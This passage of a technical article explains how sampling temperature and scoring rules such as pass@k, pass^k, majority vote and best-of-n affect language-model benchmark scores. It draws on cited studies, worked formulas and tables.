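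Differences between models matter at least as much. Li and colleagues found that model size made a clear difference, but on LiveCodeBench at T = 2, Qwen3-8B still scored 50.1%, while the larger GPT-OSS 20B had fallen to 0.7%. This may be because some models give their preferred tokens a much larger lead than others do. The formula divides every token's score by T, so a model whose token scores are exactly twice another's behaves at T = 2 as the other does at T = 1. Further training can increase these leads. Song and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B on people's preferences between answers often made the scores of its sampled answers vary less.

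The same temperature can reduce one model's accuracy much more than another's, so testing two models at the same T does not guarantee a fair comparison. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B beat Yi-1.5-9B on GSM8K by 83.5% to 82.9%. When Song and colleagues sampled from both at T = 1, Yi-1.5-9B led by 81.0% to 72.0%.

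## How the number of sampled answers changes the score

When an evaluator samples several answers to a question, the score depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a model answers the pencil question ten times. The correct answer is 291, and the model writes 291 three times, 295 four times, 408 twice and 281 once.

| Rule | Usual name | Score for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | pass@1 | 0.3 |
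| At least one answer is correct | pass@10 | 1 |
| The most frequent answer is correct | majority vote, maj@10 | 0 |
| The answer that a scoring model rates highest is correct | best-of-n | 1 or 0, depending on the pick |
| Every answer is correct | pass^10 | 0 |

A benchmark score is the average of these values over all N questions, so the same saved answers can score very high under one rule and very low under another.

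### Estimating pass@k

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p and must estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k completions and checking whether any is correct gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate, because each question can only score 0 or 1.

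Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 200 completions per problem to measure pass@k for k up to 100. They counted the correct ones and used this estimator:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The n completions contain C(n, k) different groups of k, and C(n−c, k) of those groups contain only wrong answers. The formula therefore gives the share of groups with at least one correct answer.

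With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

The shortcut of using c/n in place of p gives 1 − (1 − 3/10)^5, or 0.832. This is like picking five times from the ten completions and putting each one back, so the same wrong answer can count twice, whereas five real attempts would be five separate completions.

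The shortcut can still be closer to the truth in a particular case. If p is exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, which is what the shortcut gives when c = 3. But c varies from one set of ten completions to the next, and bias is an error in the average over all these possible counts:

| Correct answers (c) | Chance of this count if p = 0.3 | Estimate of Chen and colleagues | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
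| 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 5% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Weighted average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The shortcut is too low on average because underestimating p changes the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. If p is 0.3, the chance of five failures is 0.17. Estimating p as 0.5 lowers that figure to 0.03, while estimating it as 0.1 raises it to 0.59. The estimator of Chen and colleagues avoids this bias by calculating the share of all possible groups of five sampled completions that are all wrong. Each group has a (1 − p)^5 chance of being all wrong, so the expected share is also (1 − p)^5 for any p.

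Evaluators must apply the estimator to each question before averaging. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%. Putting the 50% average into the formula for a single question would give a pass@5 of 97%.

### Requiring every answer to be correct

The chance that k independent answers are all correct is p^k. The matching unbiased estimator is the share of groups that contain only correct answers:

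pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10 and c = 3, both answers are correct in three of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.067. The shortcut (c/n)^k gives 0.09, and for this measure it is too high on average. The estimate for k = 5 is zero because only three answers are correct. Even with nine correct answers out of ten, the estimate for k = 5 is only 0.5.

Guessing contributes almost nothing to this score. A model guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025).

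### Majority vote and the most common answer

With enough samples, a majority vote will almost certainly choose the answer the model is most likely to give, called the modal answer. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the vote is right therefore approaches 1 if the modal answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the pencil example, if the model's true probabilities are 40% for 295 and 30% for 291, a vote among 1,000 answers will almost certainly choose 295.

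The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. Voting helps most when a model's mistakes are scattered and hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake.

Majority voting can lower the overall score if a benchmark has enough questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model is right 90% of the time on 40 questions and 40% of the time on the other 60. It scores 60% on average with one sampled answer per question, but only about 40% with a majority vote over many independent samples, because the vote picks the wrong answer on nearly all of the 60 questions.

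| Answers per question (k) | Average accuracy (pass@1) | Any correct (pass@k) | Majority vote | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 95% | 59% | 24% |
| 25 | 60% | 100% | 49% | 3% |
| 101 | 60% | 100% | 41% | 0% |

Voting makes the model almost perfect on the first 40 questions, where it had little room to improve. On the other 60, it removes nearly all the correct answers that single attempts would have produced. The Gemini Team tried to avoid such losses on MMLU with a routed vote, which ignores votes without strong agreement, but this would not help when most samples share the same wrong answer.

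Extra samples eventually stop changing the result of a vote, because it settles on the model's most common answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a vote or a scoring model chose the final answer, the same increase in samples raised accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

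### Picking one answer with a scoring model

In best-of-n, a scoring method rates each of n completions, and only the highest-rated one counts. (The number n is written k elsewhere.) A correct answer too rare to win a vote can still be chosen, but only if the scoring method rates it highest.

Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, a version of OpenAI's Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval's programming problems with one attempt. When they sampled 100 programs for each problem and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the score rose to 44.5%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct on 77.5% of the problems, so on 33% of the problems this method picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. In a similar test with Codex-12B, choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities, which favours short programs, could do slightly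 worse than picking at random.

A scoring method that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on accuracy that more sampling cannot raise. Suppose an evaluator keeps drawing answers until a checker accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where t is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On a question the model gets right 1% of the time, a checker with t = 100% and f = 5% gives a final accuracy of only 17%, because most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

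*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that rejecting correct answers matters less, because the system can keep sampling until it finds another. This is true if the checker never accepts wrong answers, but in this example reducing t to 50% would lower the final accuracy from 17% to 9%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the answering model changes. It also warns that a majority vote among AI judges may not converge on the truth. Judges that share a mistake will outvote the correct judgment, just as repeated wrong answers do.

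### How pass@k grows with more attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested how far repeated sampling alone could raise pass@k. Besides MATH, they used CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must repair real software.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
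| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt, and a much weaker model solved more than that when given 250 attempts. On most tasks, coverage (here the same as pass@k) approximately followed the formula exp(a × k^b), with a and b fitted to each model and task. The fit was poor in some cases, especially on formal proofs.

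Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this pattern is puzzling. The formula implies that the share of unsolved questions falls as a power of k once k is large. But on a single question, the chance of failing all k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, as they confirmed on the MATH problems.

The average can behave differently because questions differ in p. The table compares one question the model gets right 1% of the time with a benchmark whose questions have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1:

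| Attempts (k) | Chance of no success when p = 0.01 | Average over evenly spread success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.01% |

In the last column, the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so making ten times as many attempts leaves about a tenth as many questions unsolved. The easy questions are solved in the first few attempts, so the remaining failures come from increasingly hard questions.

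Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the average unsolved share after k attempts follows a power law k^(−b) exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). If success rates are spread evenly near zero, b = 1. With b = 0.5, more questions have success rates near zero, and ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share only by a factor of about 3.2. If every question in a benchmark has a success rate well above zero, there is no power law.

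This result also lets a forecaster predict pass@k by fitting a distribution to the questions' single-attempt success rates, including the share of questions with no success so far, and calculating the curve from it. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues' method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error produced by fitting a line to the pass@k curve.

A forecast based on a small number of samples cannot reliably distinguish a low success rate from zero. If a question has no successes in 256 attempts, its success rate may be 1 in 1,000, in which case 4,096 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, or it may be zero, in which case none would be correct. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared forecasts from 256 samples with direct measurements up to k = 4,096. The forecasts were accurate near k = 256, but the data were not sufficient to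 determine the curve far beyond that.

Increasing k also changes which questions influence the score. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success, which is about 3 attempts when p = 0.3 and about 100 when p = 0.01. At k = 1,000, improving a question's success rate from 40% to 80% adds practically nothing to pass@k, but improving it from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the chance of success from 63% to 86%. (The best temperature for a whole test can therefore depend on k, although Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, notes that for a single question it does not.)

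*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that, as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of questions the model has a nonzero chance of solving. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would then score 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of questions a model solves at least, for example, 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, which separates rare successes from reliable ones.

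### Ability or lucky guessing

Pythia-160M is so small that it is unlikely to have reasoned its way through 57% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Many MATH answers are short, so the model probably guessed some of them correctly. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, which fits this explanation because guessing a whole working program is nearly impossible. However, Brown and colleagues suggest that the models failed there because they saw little code in training.

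Pure guessing can produce high scores when k is large:

| What the guesser chooses from | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 plausible numbers | 1% | 10% | 72% | 100% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999, as on AIME | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 64% |

For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a method for training models to reason, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons.

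The meaning of large-k scores became a central issue in a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers or tests its code, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

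Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and may reduce the range of problems it can solve. They chose pass@k because a vote or a scoring model could fail to select a rare correct solution, and so understate what the model could produce.

They also checked the reasoning by hand, since a model can guess a correct answer. On GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Brown and colleagues had found sound reasoning in more than 90% of 105 correct GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains most successes on GSM8K, but six problems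 are too few to draw the same conclusion for AIME.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. Under this rule, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of sampled answers (k) up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, and the trained version showed no improvement on Minerva.

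The reply shows that guessing can change the comparison on AIME, but its evidence comes from one pair of models and a judge model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times and confirmed some difficult cases by hand. Still, the judge was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, so it may have been more likely to accept solutions written in that style. Guessing also cannot explain why Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones on programming tests.

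Yang questioned whether many of the reported crossings had happened. Pass@k estimates for neighbouring values of k use the same saved answers, so a chance difference can shift a whole stretch of the curve. To count a crossing, Yang required strong evidence both that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and that it was behind at some larger one. Of nine public models with limits between about 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of models tested. But the tests often had little chance of detecting a small crossing, so failing them does not show that the curves never cross.

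The output limit could also create or hide a crossing. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems with three output limits. No crossing appeared at about 8,000 tokens. One was visible at 16,000 but lacked statistical support, and the crossing at 32,000 was statistically supported. The lowest limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's.

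Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. These are the trained models' leads over their starting models, in points:

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two small models fell behind, but there was no good evidence that the larger ones did. The loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had made the model repeat the same wrong answer. The starting model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Training can therefore affect a single answer as a majority vote would, by favouring the model's most common answer even when it is wrong.

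In a separate experiment with one base model and 3,000 problems, Yang measured pass@k directly for k up to 4,096. All four models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. A model trained to imitate example solutions stayed ahead of the base model at every k.

Training does not always narrow what a model can reach:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on unfinished base models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K.
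- In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained agent was slightly behind at k = 1 on one group of tasks and 4 points ahead at k = 64, the reverse of the usual pattern.
- On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found trained models well ahead up to k = 64, with a shrinking lead by k = 256.

A success at large k shows that the model can produce a correct output, but how much that means depends on the output. A long program that passes thorough tests is useful even if it took 1,000 attempts, but one correct letter among 1,000 multiple-choice answers is evidence of almost nothing. Rare successes also matter to model developers because, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) notes, reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model produces during training. But training that checks only final answers will also reward lucky guesses.

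### Matching the score to the use

If a reliable program can check every answer, pass@k measures the share of problems a system can solve with k attempts at each. Repeated sampling can then be good value. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues solved 29.6% of problems with five attempts each from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, at a total cost of $10.80. One attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51 in total.

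The automatic check also needs testing. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same repair. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they examined rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

Pass@1 is the appropriate score when a user sees one answer and cannot easily check it. If the product takes a vote or picks the best of several answers before replying, the evaluator should score the answer that reaches the user. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them without saying so to improve a result.

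All-correct scoring suits an agent that must not fail, such as one that issues refunds or changes medical records. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure. A 95% chance requires a success rate of about 99.95%. Neither pass@k nor a majority vote would reveal this risk of occasional failure.

In a risk assessment, one success may be enough to cause harm, so the relevant score is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts someone could realistically make. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Even seeing no successes in 100 attempts is weak reassurance, because the success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. People can also change the prompt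 after each failure, so a test that repeats one fixed prompt may underestimate the danger. However, a rare success is less useful to someone who cannot tell it apart from the failures.

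## Why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that a model's best temperature depended on how many attempts it had at each problem. A version of Codex with 679 million parameters reached its highest pass@1 on HumanEval at T = 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at T = 0.8. They explained that a higher temperature makes the samples more diverse, and that pass@k requires only one of the k samples to be correct. Most later tests have found the same pattern, but diversity is only part of the explanation. A higher temperature also helps on some questions and hurts on others, and the number of attempts determines which questions affect the score most.

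### The pattern in later measurements

Orly and colleagues calculated the best single temperature for different numbers of attempts, using the four models whose success rates they had measured question by question:

| Model and test | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, LiveCodeBench | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
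| GPT-OSS 20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, LiveCodeBench | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The best temperature also rose for all four models on Hi-ToM. The small dips in the table mean little because scores near the peak are almost equal. For example, with 16 attempts, GPT-OSS 20B solves 79.6% of the LiveCodeBench questions at T = 0.8 and 79.4% at T = 0.9.

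Further training can also raise the best temperature. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, did best at T = 0 with one attempt and at T = 1 with 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature may make up for a narrower range of outputs.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found a similar pattern for majority votes. On MATH, the best temperature for Mistral-7B-Instruct was low with few answers per question and higher with more, though the best range changed only slowly beyond 32 answers. They then gave 13 models 128 attempts at each of 200 MATH problems and took a majority vote. They also gave an overlapping set of 13 models 128 attempts at each of 100 short programming problems from the MBPP set, and counted a problem as solved if any program passed the tests (pass@128).

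The models trained on the task tolerated higher temperatures, as Codex-S did. On MATH, the Mistral 7B base model stayed within two points of its best score from T = 0.3 to 0.7, and a version trained on mathematics did so from 0.5 to 1.5.

### Choosing a temperature from entropy

Du and colleagues also developed a way to choose a temperature without knowing any correct answers. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

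H = −sum_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. To choose a temperature, the method has the model answer sample questions at T = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and averages the entropy over all the tokens it writes at each temperature. The average rises slowly at first and then rapidly, probably because one unsuitable token makes another more likely. The method takes the logarithm of this curve and picks the temperature at which it starts to bend upward. For pass@k, it adds 0.1 to that temperature, since only one of the k answers has to be correct.

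Accuracy at the chosen temperature was within two points of the best score for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of the 13 on MBPP. On average, it was 0.3 points below the score at each model's best temperature on MATH and 0.6 points below on MBPP. With the best single temperature for all models, the average gap was 0.8 points on MATH (at T = 0.7) and 0.9 on MBPP (at T = 0.9). The method therefore gained at most half a point over the best fixed temperature, but finding that temperature required the correct answers, which the method does not need. Du and colleagues designed and tested the method for large numbers of samples, so it does not indicate the best temperature for pass@1.

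### One question has one best temperature

On a single question, the best temperature for pass@k is the same for every k. If p is the model's success rate at some temperature, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever p rises. The temperature with the highest p therefore gives the highest pass@2 and pass@100. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point this out in an appendix to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

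More diverse samples can even be less likely to include a correct answer. Suppose that at T = 0.2 a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. At T = 1 it gives the correct answer 20% of the time, and its wrong answers are almost all different. Five samples at T = 1 include a correct answer only 67% of the time, compared with 83% at T = 0.2.

Slocum and colleagues found that by the time a model had produced 128 solutions, 30 to 40% of them were repeats. A new wrong solution wastes an attempt just as a repeated one does, so a higher temperature helps on a question only if it makes each attempt more likely to be correct.

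This argument assumes independent attempts, one temperature for all of them and a checker that makes no mistakes. It does not apply to a majority vote, where diversity among the wrong answers does matter. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time at T = 0.3 and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. At T = 1 it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time. The lower temperature is better for one attempt, but a vote over many answers will almost always be wrong at T = 0.3 and right at T = 1. (Temperature can change which complete answer is most common even though it never changes the order of single tokens.)

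When an unreliable scoring model picks the answer, higher temperatures can hurt accuracy more as the number of attempts grows. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested two Gemma models on MATH. The best temperature for pass@k rose with k. But when a scoring model picked the answer, accuracy generally fell as the number of attempts grew, and it fell faster at higher temperatures. This is probably because more attempts and higher temperatures both produce more wrong answers that the scoring model might rate highest.

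### More attempts shift the weight to hard questions

A benchmark's best temperature can change with k even though no single question's does, because the score is an average over questions that respond differently. For one question, the effect of a small change in temperature on pass@k is

d(pass@k)/dT = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × dp/dT

The last factor is the change in the question's success rate, and k(1 − p)^(k−1) is the weight this change receives in the score:

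| Success rate of the question | Weight at k = 1 | Weight at k = 10 | Weight at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.9 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 1 | 9.1 | 37 |

With one attempt per question, a small gain in success rate raises the benchmark score by the same amount on any question. With 100 attempts, the gain matters only on hard questions, such as one with a 1% success rate, because the model almost always solves easier ones at least once. If a higher temperature helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones, the benchmark's best temperature therefore rises with the number of attempts. This pattern is common, because only questions that the model gets wrong at temperature 0 can gain from randomness.

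Slocum and colleagues measured the effect separately for GSM8K problems of different difficulty, using a version of Mistral 7B trained on preferences between answers:

| Problems | One attempt, T = 1 | One attempt, T = 1.1 | 128 attempts, T = 1 | 128 attempts, T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 26.4% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 6.1% | 85.3% | 80.2% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 54.1% |

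On easy problems, the higher temperature lowered the share solved by almost eight points with one attempt but by almost nothing with 128. On hard problems, it lowered the share slightly with one attempt and raised it by more than five points with 128. The hard problems must differ in how they respond to temperature, because if they all responded alike, the same temperature would have done better at both numbers of attempts. The benefit also had a limit, since at T = 1.2 the model solved only 21.7% of the hard problems in 128 attempts.

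Slocum and colleagues also suggest that a higher temperature helps by making success rates vary more between questions. Jeong objects that more variation around the same average can only lower pass@k or leave it unchanged. For example, if a model solves each of two questions half the time, its pass@2 is 75%. If it solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, its average success rate is the same, but its pass@2 is 59%. Whether a higher temperature helps therefore depends on which questions it improves, because the same gain in success rate raises pass@k more on a question the model rarely solves.

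### A condition under which the best temperature cannot fall

Jeong proved a condition that is enough to guarantee the usual pattern. At every temperature, a small increase must help questions with low success rates proportionally more than those with high success rates, or hurt them proportionally less. (Going from 1% to 2% is a larger proportional gain than going from 50% to 60%.) In symbols, the condition concerns

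m_T(u) = E[dp/dT | p = u] / u

E averages dp/dT over all questions whose success rate at temperature T is u, so m_T(u) is their average proportional response. If m_T(u) never increases as u increases, and the benchmark's pass@k has a single peak as temperature changes, then raising k never lowers the best temperature.

In the proof, the slope of the benchmark's pass@k with respect to temperature equals a weighted average of these proportional responses, multiplied by a positive number. Each question has the weight p(1 − p)^(k−1). Adding one attempt multiplies each weight by 1 − p, which shifts the average toward questions with low success rates. Under the condition, these questions have higher proportional responses, so adding an attempt cannot lower the average. If pass@k is rising or level at some temperature, pass@k with more attempts therefore cannot be falling there, and its peak must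 be at that temperature or above.

Jeong illustrates this with two equally large groups of questions, for temperatures between 0 and 1:

p_easy = 0.60 − 0.30T

p_hard = 0.25 + 0.15T

The resulting benchmark scores are:

| k | T = 0 | T = 0.32 | T = 0.54 | T = 0.67 | T = 1 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 40.1% | 38.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 75.7% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 72.1% | 0.32 |
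| 5 | 87.6% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 87.7% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.67 |

With one attempt, raising the temperature lowers accuracy on the easy questions by twice as much as it raises accuracy on the hard ones, so T = 0 is best. With ten attempts at T = 0, all ten fail on only 0.01% of the easy questions but on 5.6% of the hard ones, so raising the temperature now helps the hard questions more than it hurts the easy ones. As the number of attempts k grows further, the best temperature approaches 0.78, where each attempt has a 36.7% chance of success in both groups. Above that temperature, the questions that were easy at T = 0 are the harder ones.

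The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In Jeong's counterexample, a fifth of the questions have a success rate of 0.70 − 0.60T and the other four fifths have 0.20 + 0.60T. With one attempt, T = 1 is best because it raises the majority's success rate to 80%. But the minority's success rate is then only 10%, so additional attempts give those questions more weight and lower the best temperature to 0.97 for two attempts and 0.72 for three. It approaches 0.42 as k grows. The condition fails here because, at high temperatures, raising the temperature further hurts the questions with the lowest success rates.

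Jeong ran no experiments on language models, so how often real benchmarks meet the condition is unknown. This could be checked with success rates for individual questions at neighbouring temperatures, like those Orly and colleagues collected.

### Mixing temperatures

If different questions need different temperatures, an evaluator could spread the attempts over several temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave four Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one attempt at T = 0. Across five benchmarks, the share of questions the models solved was on average 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6, though they also had 12 times as many attempts.

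Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts at a single temperature on AIME 2025. The extra attempts produced some new correct answers, but none of these had valid reasoning, as judged by GPT-5. Spreading the attempts over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems.

Some problems may seem to need a particular temperature only because of chance. In one reported example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have a 14% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9.

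Orly and colleagues compared strategies with the same total number of attempts, k. They calculated the best mix of temperatures for each k and found that it beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of this advantage disappeared when they also chose the single temperature to suit k. On LiveCodeBench, for k up to 512, the best mix was at most about half a point ahead of the best single temperature, even when they chose and scored both on the same questions.

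Mixing temperatures adds so little partly because it divides the attempts between them. Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures. Each has a 2% success rate at its own best temperature, practically zero at the other's, and 1.5% at a temperature in the middle. With 50 attempts per question, splitting them equally between the two best temperatures gives each question 25 useful attempts and a 40% chance of at least one success. Using the middle temperature for all 50 gives each a 53% chance. When success rates are this low, splitting is better only if the rate at the best temperature is more than about twice the rate at the middle temperature.

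Mixing temperatures also adds little because the questions that matter most for a given number of attempts are similarly hard. Orly and colleagues found that such questions usually have overlapping ranges of good temperatures, so one temperature can work for most of them. Splitting attempts equally across a wide range of temperatures wastes some on unsuitable ones. With 512 attempts split this way, Mistral 7B scored 83.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 89.1% at the best single temperature. An equal split is still a reasonable fallback for someone who cannot tune the temperature.

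### A pass@k curve measured at one temperature

A pass@k curve usually comes from one set of samples at one temperature, and it may understate what the model can do at one end or the other. These are Mistral 7B's results on LiveCodeBench:

| k | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 | Best single temperature for this k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% (T = 0.3) |
| 4 | 27.4% | 28.9% | 30.8% (T = 0.7) |
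| 16 | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.5% (T = 0.8) |
| 64 | 49.5% | 65.1% | 65.8% (T = 0.9) |
| 512 | 66.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% (T = 1.0) |

After 512 attempts, the model still fails on a third of these questions at T = 0.3, but on only a ninth at T = 1.0. An evaluator who measured only at T = 0.3 would therefore underestimate how many of them the model can solve. A forecast of pass@k based on success rates at T = 0.3 would have the same problem, even if it were accurate for that temperature.

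Using one temperature for every k does not always lower accuracy much. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B has its best pass@16 at T = 1.2, and its pass@1 there is only 1.4 points below its best. At T = 0.1 it has its best pass@1, but its pass@16 is 12.5 points below its best. Chen and colleagues used T = 0.6 for every k on a harder set of programming problems and noted that a lower temperature could have improved their pass@1 scores.

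Using the same temperature for two models can also distort the comparison between their curves. Reinforcement learning may narrow a model's outputs, as extra training seems to have done for Codex-S, and such a model may need a higher temperature at large k. If an evaluator runs both models at a low temperature, the base model may overtake the trained one partly because that temperature suits it better. Wu and colleagues' comparison favoured the base model in another way. They found that on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B could match a version trained with reinforcement learning, but they spread only the base model's attempts over many temperatures and kept the trained model at T = 1.4.

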